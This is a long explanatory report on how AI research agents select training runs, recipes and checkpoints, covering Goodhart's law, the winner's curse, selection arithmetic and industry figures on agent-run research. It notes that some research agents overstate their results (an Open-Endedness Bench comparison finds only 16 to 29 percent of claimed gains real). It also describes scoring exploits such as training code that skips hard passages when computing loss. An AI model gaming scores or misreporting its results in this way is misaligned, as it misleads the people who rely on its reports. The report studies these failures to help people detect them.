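# How AI research agents change the selection of training runs, recipes and checkpoints

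## Two loops of optimization and the ways a winner can mislead

Developers of machine-learning models optimize at two levels. Within a single training run, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Across runs, developers train several versions, compare them by some score and keep the best. Textbooks call this choice between versions model selection or hyperparameter optimization. Until recently, people made it themselves, sometimes with the help of fairly simple search programs. Research agents, which are language models with tools, now do parts of this work. They propose a change, run the experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. An agent can try many more versions than a person would, and no one has to check why a particular version scored best. The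 version with the best score is not always the one its developers wanted, for reasons that predate agents.

### Twenty runs, one winner

Suppose a team trains a small language model twenty times to get a base for a customer-support assistant. Each run has its own recipe, made up of a learning rate (the size of gradient descent's steps), a strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and a mix of data. Each run also has a random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The inner loop is gradient descent adjusting the weights within each run to reduce the training loss. After the runs finish, the team computes each model's loss on a validation set, text that none of the models saw in training, and keeps the model with the lowest loss. The outer loop is this choice among the twenty models, together with any later rounds of new recipes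 and comparisons.

A candidate is anything the outer loop compares. Here the candidates are finished runs, but they can also be recipes, pieces of training code or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from some point during training. The score is the number used to rank the candidates, in this case validation loss. It is only a proxy for the intended goal, which is what the team wants, in this case an assistant that answers customers well. No gradient flows from the validation loss back into the weights, but choosing one model out of twenty still determines which weights the team keeps.

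Real searches are often larger. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, planned 1,008 short runs to study just two settings, learning rate and batch size, across nine models and four customer datasets. They selected learning rates by validation loss.

### What makes the selection stronger

Outer-loop pressure is how strongly selection by score shapes what the team keeps. It grows with the number and variety of candidates and with how directly the search follows the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes selection as a threshold, where a decision-maker admits only options whose measured value reaches some level *c*. Keeping the best of twenty candidates sets *c* so high that only one reaches it, and keeping the best of two thousand usually sets it higher.

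*Goodhart's Curse* describes an auction in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus some random error. No bidder is biased, but the winner is probably somebody who bid too high. The more options there are, the larger the average error in the one that wins.

Variety makes this worse when some candidates are harder to measure than others. The same essay imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and the other five are worth minus $20, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten. Variety can also mislead when the same score means different things for different candidates. When O'Neill and colleagues held model, dataset and recipe type fixed, lower validation loss went with better task quality, with rank correlations between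 −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be a perfect match). The relation did not carry over from one model family to another.

The effect of a search that reacts to the score is less clear. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first who manages it very likely speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and ends up paying someone who looked up the translation on the way. Choosing among twenty recipes that a team fixed in advance is like Alice's method, while gradient descent on the score would be like Bob's. The post concedes that real outer loops fall between the two, because developers use the scores of earlier ideas to choose the next ones.

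*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) provides some evidence on that middle ground. It compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses past scores to decide which settings to try. Bayesian optimization was slightly more likely than random search to end on a worse setting than one it had already found, but the loss was smaller when it did. The experiments used conventional models, datasets of at most 5,000 examples and a fixed set of possible settings. A search that can rewrite the training code can respond to past scores in many more ways.

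### Edge instantiation and Goodhart's law

Some writers on AI alignment expect strong selection to produce extreme winners. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an online reference entry last edited in March 2016, argues that the option that maximizes a stated goal tends to lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where it looks bizarre to the person who stated the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this point earlier in response to Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile and training that goal on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough maximizer would fill space with molecular smileys, because making each face as small as possible produces the most things that might count as smiling faces.

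Hibbard's goal put no limit on the size of the faces, and as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed, maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Vague wording is only part of the problem, because the highest-scoring thing that resembles a smile is systematically unusual, while one picked at random might well be ordinary. The argument concerns hypothetical agents with enormous freedom of action, and Arbital rates the problem as much less severe for weaker systems. A sweep over twenty learning rates contains few unusual solutions for a search to find.

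Forbidding one bad solution may only move the search to the most similar solution that the ban does not cover, which scores well for the same reasons. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this problem with the example of a happiness-maximizing system that plans to administer cocaine after its programmers forbid heroin.

Goodhart's law is more general. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses, and two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection.

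In the regressional form, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus random noise. Selecting for high *M* selects for high *G* and for lucky noise at once, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its measured one. If goal and noise both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected goal value of a candidate with measured value *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(noise)),

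which comes to half of *m* when the two vary equally. The winner disappoints, but it is still the best bet on offer. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact.

In the extremal form, the measure tracked the goal over the range that people had observed, but selection leads outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the link between measured wind speed and damage changes exactly where the readings are highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal error to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A team that drafts basketball players by height alone will pick some mediocre ones, a regressional error that is easy to anticipate. An extremal failure can arrive with little or no warning because nothing in the ordinary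 range indicates it.

The practical difference is whether the top scorer is still a sensible choice. *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody had yet convincingly explained when the damaging version applies, but that picking the maximum works well when measure and goal follow a joint normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, supply part of the missing condition. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Over-optimizing the measure may be useless for the goal or may harm it, and long tails favour the bad outcomes.

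### Four kinds of misleading winner

The winner of the team's twenty runs may have the lowest validation loss and still be the wrong model to keep. This can happen for any of four reasons, and each needs its own check.

A chance winner is a run that scored best through luck in a noisy measurement, perhaps because its seed produced a favourable start. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that with an unreasonably large number of options "we might just get lucky". A team can check by rerunning the recipe with a new seed. If the win was luck, the score falls back towards the rest of the field. The lucky checkpoint may still be perfectly good to use, but the team would be mistaken to use the same recipe for its next model.

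An overfit winner suits the particular examples in the validation set but does worse on others of the same kind, so testing it on fresh data will expose the problem. Schneider and colleagues describe a related effect called overtuning, in which the search drops a setting that was better on unseen data in favour of one with a better validation score. They reanalysed published tuning runs, leaving out those where tuning barely improved on the starting point. About 60 percent of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, while in about 10 percent it was severe enough to erase the search's entire gain.

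An exploit gets a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. In the twenty-run example, a variant whose code skipped the hardest passages when computing the loss would win without predicting anything better. A rerun would reproduce the low loss, and so would fresh data run through the same code, so somebody has to read the method to catch the exploit. A shared scoring rule also helps. O'Neill and colleagues admitted a run to their analysis only if it beat the untuned model when both were scored on the same parts of the text.

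An edge solution scores highly because it lies in an extreme or unusual region where the score no longer tracks the intended goal. The score is correct and repeats when measured again. The problem shows up on a different measure of the same goal, such as how well the model answers customers once the team has finished training it.

Exploits and edge solutions overlap, since both take advantage of a gap between score and goal. The molecular smileys could be called either. The difference is whether the candidate does the task in the sense the score was meant to capture, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, provides a borderline case. One of its settings, β, is part of the loss formula, so changing β can lower the loss even if the model's answers stay the same. A search that tuned β for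 the lowest loss would be changing the measure along with the model, possibly without anybody intending a trick. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that validation loss is a poor guide in such sweeps. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration and 1 the worst, the configuration with the lowest loss landed on average between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on the group of benchmarks.

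| | Rerun, new seed | Fresh data, same kind | Reading the method | Different measure of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance winner | falls back | the one checkpoint may hold up | nothing to find | may hold up |
| Overfit winner | mostly holds up | falls back | seldom visible | usually falls back |
| Exploit | holds up | depends on the exploit | visible to a careful reader | falls back |
| Edge solution | holds up | holds up | may look ordinary | falls back |

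### A winner that only a different measure exposes

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) give an example from ordinary model training in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that differed only in weight decay, using 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the amount researchers usually consider compute-optimal. The default weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0, so a team that selected by loss would keep the default.

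That win would very probably hold up in a rerun and on new validation text. Earlier work by Bergsma and colleagues had also found that lower weight decay improves the loss of heavily trained models, and comparing only three values is unlikely to produce a winner that fits particular examples by chance. The training code wouldn't look odd to a reader either, since most published recipes use 0.1. But when Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six reasoning datasets, the one with a weight decay of 0.3 performed best on average. They attribute the advantage to how readily a model adapts to further training, which validation loss does not measure.

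A value of 0.1 does not look extreme, so this is a mild example of an edge solution. The length of training is more unusual. At 20 tokens per parameter, the values that gave the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning were both above 0.1, and for one of the four models they were the same. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which long pre-training itself makes models less adaptable.

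Validation loss can be a useful score. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven variants with augmented data had lower validation loss than the baseline and beat its average accuracy of 41.0 percent, though the rankings by loss and accuracy did not match exactly. The models had only 150 million parameters, and their accuracy was tested straight after pre-training, with no further training.

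The timing of a second measure matters. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models whose learning rate shrank towards the end of pre-training with models whose rate did not. In a long run on two trillion tokens, the shrinking schedule gave a lower loss and slightly better accuracy before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models with a constant or only moderately reduced rate often did as well or better. A team that chose the shrinking schedule for its lower loss would have seen that choice confirmed if it ran benchmarks only before fine-tuning.

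## How agents run training experiments, and on what scale

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) and is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### One loop, step by step

Autoresearch has three main files. The first, train.py, defines the model and how it learns. The agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The second, prepare.py, handles the data and scoring. The third, program.md, contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes in ordinary English. These instructions forbid the agent to change prepare.py or install new software packages.

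Karpathy's *AutoResearch Explorer* divides the loop into four steps. The agent reads the three files. It then forms a hypothesis about what would help and edits train.py to test it. Next, it trains a model for exactly five minutes and reads the score on validation text. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. This gives about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight.

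Each edit is a candidate in the outer loop and is accepted only if it beats the best one so far. An accepted edit becomes a commit, a saved version in Git, the system programmers use to track changes. The agent bases its next experiment on the latest commit, so improvements accumulate, according to Karpathy's announcement as reproduced by Garry's List.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits that the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. A lower number means better predictions:

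bits per byte = total loss on the text ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

The total loss is the sum, over every token, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum into bits. Tokens are the chunks into which a model splits text. A model with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so models with different vocabularies can't be compared by loss per token, but they can be compared by loss per byte because the number of bytes is the same. In one overnight session of 126 experiments, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

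The time limit also affects which edits win. An edit that lets the model process more text in five minutes can win even if the model learns no more from each passage, while an edit that helps only after several hours of training will lose. The search therefore finds a recipe that works well for five-minute runs on one machine. The same recipe may not suit a longer run, as the OLMo-2 experiments on weight decay showed.

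### From a small model to a larger one

Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his compact codebase for training chat models. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 modifications and kept the 20 or so that lowered validation loss, an acceptance rate of about 3 percent.

He then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by about 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) describes this second model as larger but still fairly small.

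This is better evidence than another low score on the small model would have been, because the test used a different model and a different measure, the time training took to reach a fixed level of quality. Changes that had all won by luck would be unlikely to save 11 percent. According to gu-log, the benefits of the 20 changes added up, but the test measured them only together, so it cannot show that each one helped. A handful may have produced most of the gain. The result also comes from one session on one codebase, and according to gu-log, tricks found on small models usually fail on bigger ones.

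For a second round, Karpathy rewrote program.md to include a sentence suggesting that the agent look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project that collects ways to speed up the training of a similar model. The agent did a lot of tuning, but the suggestion also led it to try new architectural features, some of which helped. Training time fell further, to 1.65 hours.

### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

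Autoresearch is a greedy search. It keeps one version of the code and accepts only edits that immediately improve the score, so it discards edits that would help only in combination with others.

Other agents keep several versions and choose which to develop next. In a tree search, the agent can branch from any version, so it can return to an earlier one if its current approach fails. AIDE, for example, alternates between improving its best version and repairing ones that crashed. The AI Scientist v2 picks the most promising branch at each stage with the help of a journal that a language model keeps. AIRA uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances returning to versions that have scored well against trying ones it has seldom visited. Evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve maintain populations of programs, and a language model writes altered copies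 of the better ones. A developer can also run several agents in parallel, and if they share their results, each can build on the others' discoveries. The first AI Scientist generates a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, without sharing results between them.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six of these agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Agents normally come with their own code editors and other tools, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from the search strategy. The study therefore gave all six the same editor, the same system for running experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.4. Each agent attempted every task three times, for 324 searches in all. In each search, it had 100 steps to improve an existing method, where a step was one execution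 of the validation command. The agents saw only validation results. The benchmark software then tested the version with the best validation result once on held-out data.

The measure of success was the improvement over the starting method divided by the difference between the best and worst possible scores. For accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 would count as 0.15. Results worse than the starting method counted as zero.

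| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement on held-out data | Steps with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | tree search with a journal | 0.193 | 73% |
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 | 82% |
| AIDE | tree search with repairs | 0.178 | 89% |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary | 0.151 | 83% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 77% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 79% |

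On average, the simplest strategy did nearly as well as the most elaborate one, but results differed greatly between tasks. On a privacy task, autoresearch improved the score by 0.575 and AIRA by only 0.011. On one of the representation-learning tasks, autoresearch improved the score by only 0.003, while The AI Scientist v2 improved it by 0.113.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well where many small edits help and stalls where most edits fail. To test this, they built an agent that begins greedily and branches out once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, more than any of the other six agents. They regard this as preliminary support, and the result should be read with caution because they designed the new agent after studying results on the same 18 tasks they tested it on.

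Searching more widely did not reliably help. An agent's final result had almost no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution it tried (0.012) or the number of tokens it used, and a weak positive correlation with how far its code moved from the starting point (0.115). Autoresearch reached its best validation score at step 91 on average, but less than a fifth of its improvement came in the second half of the search. Many of its late improvements must therefore have been very small, and small improvements are the hardest to tell apart from noise.

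The benchmark does not closely resemble the training of large language models, since every validation run had to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU. The shared tools may also have put some agents at a disadvantage. The first version, *FML-bench* (2025), ran each agent three times and reported the round that did best on the test set, which itself selects for lucky runs. The 2026 version improves on this by reporting the average of the three.

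### Which decisions people hand over

Running training experiments requires deciding what to try, when to launch a run, which version or checkpoint to keep, when to stop and what to use as the score. A developer can give an agent some of these decisions and keep the others. In autoresearch, the agent decides what to try and launches the runs. It also selects what to keep, but by a fixed rule that leaves it no discretion. Karpathy chose the score and the length of each run, and a person can end the search at any time.

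OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

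OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

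That fraction is a share of the text that agents produce, which is a rough guide to influence. A plan of a few lines may determine what hundreds of runs will test, as Karpathy's change to program.md did on a small scale. Still, the fraction fits with OpenAI's account of who sets the direction. Agents also need help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

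The scheme is less informative about checkpoints. Choosing one involves both analysing results and deciding what to continue, so the breakdown does not show whether a person or an agent made the choice.

Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes a filing that Anthropic made before its planned stock-market listing, reported in November 2026. The filing lists running experiments, generating and processing training data, and automating evaluations and safety audits among the growing uses of its model Claude. Automating an evaluation can mean that Claude runs a test that people wrote, or that Claude writes the test. When Claude writes the test, it helps to decide what counts as a good model, but Rai does not say how often that happens.

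### How much of the work agents do

The two companies have published several measures of how much research their agents do. All the figures are self-reported, and both companies sell the agents they are measuring.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, rose as well, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably, so the figures cannot show how many of the extra experiments are due to agents.

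By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday counted as eight hours. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research. One person can run many agents and subagents at once, and the measure counts all their hours whether or not they achieve anything.

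Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September, rates tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

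To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how each task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. Anthropic was thus using its own model to judge that model's contribution. A systematic error in those judgements could affect the 26 percent figure considerably, but the error would have to change over time to explain the whole rise since February.

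Raj also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Some of them may have been fixing infrastructure, writing reports or doing nothing, so this figure doesn't measure the number of training runs. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic study, which found that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. When a person has to approve the next step, the number of experiments still depends on how quickly that person responds.

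The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions.

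Outsiders cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also estimated the speed of progress, which may not match the number of experiments. A laboratory could double its speed by choosing better experiments without running more of them, or it could run ten times as many and gain little.

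### Why small runs multiply and large ones stay few

An agent saves people the work of writing code, starting runs and reading results, but it does much less to reduce the computing that a run requires. A researcher who needs 15 minutes of her own time for each experiment can do 32 in an eight-hour day, however many GPUs she has. An agent that works day and night on five-minute runs can do up to 288 a day on a single GPU. But if an experiment occupies every machine in a data centre for a month, the agent has to wait the month, just as she would.

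The number of runs is therefore set by whichever resource runs out first:

number of runs = min(*T*/*t*, *C*/*c*)

Here *T* is the available working time, *t* the working time per run, *C* the available compute and *c* the compute per run. Agents increase *T* and reduce *t*. This produces more runs only where working time, rather than compute, was the limit, which is mostly true of small experiments that need little compute.

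The compute needed for a training run rises steeply with the size of the model. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. If developers also use 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal amount, then a model with *N* parameters needs about 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Making the model 100 times larger therefore takes 10,000 times more compute, so a developer could train 10,000 models with 100 million parameters each using the compute needed for one model with 10 billion.

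For this reason developers search at small scale, then try the most promising recipes on larger models. OpenAI describes this pattern in its own research, where researchers design improvements, test them at scale and add the winning ideas to a core training run. Karpathy also applied the results of 700 small experiments to a larger model.

Compute may become a tighter limit as agents remove other obstacles. OpenAI already calls it a "gating factor" for progress and expects it may matter more in future. Tom's Hardware describes a scenario from Anthropic in which models can fully improve themselves, and how fast they do so depends almost entirely on available compute. But METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, although Infobae notes that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

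In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to run its new model Astra in more secure environments after finding preliminary signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to other experiments. If so, researchers redirected most of the freed compute within a week, and limiting the largest runs can increase the number of smaller ones.

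The number of full-size runs is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates were tried to produce a finished model. A laboratory may train only one full-size model, using a recipe that won thousands of comparisons among smaller ones. The search that produced Karpathy's 24-layer recipe covered about 700 candidates, of which about 680 were rejected. The rejected edits count because any of them could have won with a lucky score.

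The number of candidates can also grow without any new full-size run. A long training run saves many checkpoints, and comparing them requires only evaluation. Fine-tuning a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it from scratch, so sweeps as large as that of O'Neill and colleagues are practical. An agent that takes over this later stage can make hundreds of comparisons using a single expensive model as the starting point.

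## What comparing more candidates does to the winner

Each of the roughly 680 edits that Karpathy's agent rejected could have won by luck. The amount of luck in a winning score depends more on how much real improvement is left to find than on the number of edits.

### Quality plus error

A simple model splits each candidate's score into two parts:

observed score = true quality + error

True quality is the average score a team would get from many reruns, scored correctly on fresh text. Error is everything else, mostly luck from the random seed and the choice of validation examples. In what follows, higher is better, so a fall of 0.01 bits per byte counts as a gain of 0.01.

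If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the scores are normally distributed too. The best score among *n* independent candidates is then expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.14 for 700 and 3.85 for 10,000. This distance grows slowly because very high values are rare in a normal distribution. A common approximation is √(2 ln *n*), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it works only for large *n*. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is about 1.03.

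Error accounts for a fixed share of the winner's lead over the average candidate:

share due to error = var(error) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Comparing more candidates gives the winner a larger lead, but the proportion of that lead due to luck stays the same, because the formula for that proportion does not include the number of candidates. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

If all the candidates are identical, the winner's lead is entirely luck. Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* tested something close to this case by trying up to 10,000 random seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. Accuracy did not vary much overall, but it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that did far better or worse than average.

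### Early and late in a search

Suppose an agent is tuning a small language model, and the error in each candidate's score has a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte. Early in the search, the candidates' true quality varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A tenth of the winner's lead over the average candidate is then error. The top scorer among 700 candidates looks 0.0099 better than average but is really 0.0089 better.

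Once the agent has found the big improvements, the true quality of the remaining ideas varies by only 0.0005. The best of 700 then looks 0.0035 better but is actually only 0.0007 better, so four fifths of its apparent lead is error.

| Candidates | Lead in standard deviations | Early: looks better by | Early: is better by | Late: looks better by | Late: is better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |
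| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0079 | 0.0071 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |
| 700 | 3.14 | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | 0.0035 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.0122 | 0.0110 | 0.0043 | 0.0009 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases the winner's true gain by only about half, both early and late in the search. Running out of good ideas has a much larger effect. With 700 candidates, the true gain late in the search is about a thirteenth of what it was early on. An agent that continues after using up the good ideas will still show steady progress, mostly because of luck.

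The choice between testing more ideas and repeating each test also depends on the stage of the search. The nanoGPT speedrun is a challenge to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), a record there has to hold as the average of eight seeds. Averaging eight runs cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.001 to about 0.00035. With 700 runs, a team could test 87 candidates eight times each instead of 700 candidates once. Late in the search, this would raise the winner's true gain over the average candidate from 0.0007 to about 0.0010. Early on, it would reduce the gain from 0.0089 to about 0.0073, because the team would miss too many good ideas.

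The table compares the winner with the average candidate, but a developer wants to beat the current version. Most edits to a well-tuned recipe make it worse. If the average late candidate is 0.002 worse than the current version, the best of 700 will look 0.0015 better than that version but actually be 0.0013 worse.

Hu and Tang found a similar change between early and late rounds when they had Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions. They compared each round's four rewrites on a small selection set and also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. On TREC, a question-classification task, 75 to 100 percent of the first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After that first success, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task.

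They then checked the normal model by choosing each round's winner on some of the held-out items and measuring its lead on the rest. When they used 16 items to choose, the winner's lead over the round's average on the remaining items was between 1 and 51 percent of its lead on those 16. The normal model predicted this ratio to within 0.064 on average, but it predicted too high a ratio where a few rewrites scored extremely badly. Changing instructions takes far fewer resources than changing training recipes, but the same selection arithmetic applies to both.

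### How large the error is in practice

An error of 0.001 bits per byte is plausible for a small model on a stable machine. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a 5.5-million-parameter language model that differed only in their starting weights. Their perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) averaged 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If a token covers about four bytes of text, that standard deviation is equivalent to roughly 0.0012 bits per byte.

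Starting weights may be the main source of this luck. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs that its author did after noticing how little his attempted improvements had lowered the loss. The best improvement had lowered it by 2 percent, and another by only 0.3 percent. Changing the starting weights had quite a large effect, while other randomness during training had fairly little.

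The larger the error, the more of a recorded improvement could be luck. In the overnight session of 126 experiments, the score improved by 0.0282. If the error is 0.001, the luckiest of 126 equally good candidates would lead by only about 0.0026, so nearly all of the improvement would be real. If the error is 0.01, luck alone could produce a lead of about 0.026, almost as large as the improvement. Finding out which case applies requires rerunning the unchanged code several times on the same machine.

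### When a lucky score becomes the bar

Autoresearch decides whether to keep each edit as it goes, instead of picking the best of 700 at the end. This creates two problems that the simple model doesn't include.

One effect is that the agent accepts some useless edits. If none of 700 edits had any effect, the first would still have a one in two chance of scoring higher than the starting version, the second a one in three chance of setting a new record, and so on. The agent would accept about six of them (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1). Karpathy's agent kept about 20, too many for luck alone, although several could have been useless. Useless edits accumulate in the code, but the luck that got them accepted doesn't accumulate in the score, because the agent measures each new version afresh.

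A lucky score also makes good edits less likely to be accepted. Suppose the current version's recorded score is 0.002 better than its true score, and the next edit is a real improvement of 0.001. With an error of 0.001 per run, the edit has about a 16 percent chance of beating the recorded score, compared with 84 percent if the recorded score had been accurate.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that share results and guard against lucky scores. The system measures how much scores vary between seeds, and an improvement small enough to be noise has to win again on a second seed before it becomes the new baseline. The paper also compares AutoScientists with Autoresearch, starting both from a strong model that the team of agents had found. Autoresearch tried 100 edits and accepted none, while AutoScientists accepted seven improvements.

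If none of the 100 edits had mattered and the starting score had been ordinary, autoresearch would have had only a 1 in 101 chance of accepting none of them. So either the starting score was lucky or most of the edits did harm. The seven later successes suggest that improvements remained. But the two systems also chose their experiments differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bar.

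Although a high bar keeps out good candidates, it has the advantage of keeping out lucky ones too. With 16 selection items, Hu and Tang found that changes that replaced an already selected version overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 their model predicts for a comparison on fresh data. They suspect a mechanism they call lock-in, but did not test it separately.

Greedy acceptance can let in many false improvements. *PACE* (2026) tested small agents that rewrite their own prompts and whose answers vary randomly between attempts. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and an audit that removed the randomness from the answers found that 72 to 100 percent of them were false improvements. The damage was smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Held-out accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the weakest model, which has half a billion parameters, but a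 three-billion-parameter model suffered no net harm even though all its accepted changes were false improvements.

Research agents also claim gains they have not established. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, compared agents' claims with the logged results of 119 runs on language-model training, chip design and a training-speed record. Only 16 to 29 percent of the claimed improvements were real. Noise can lead to a false claim, but an agent can also misread a result or skip the comparison.

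Evidence that stricter acceptance rules help is mixed. In *PACE*, statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy at its starting level. Hu and Tang tried several rules over whole searches, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance. Choosing a winner on half of the selection items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower, a difference within the noise. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC for one model and 12.3 for another, because it rejected too many good changes along with those that had scored well by chance.

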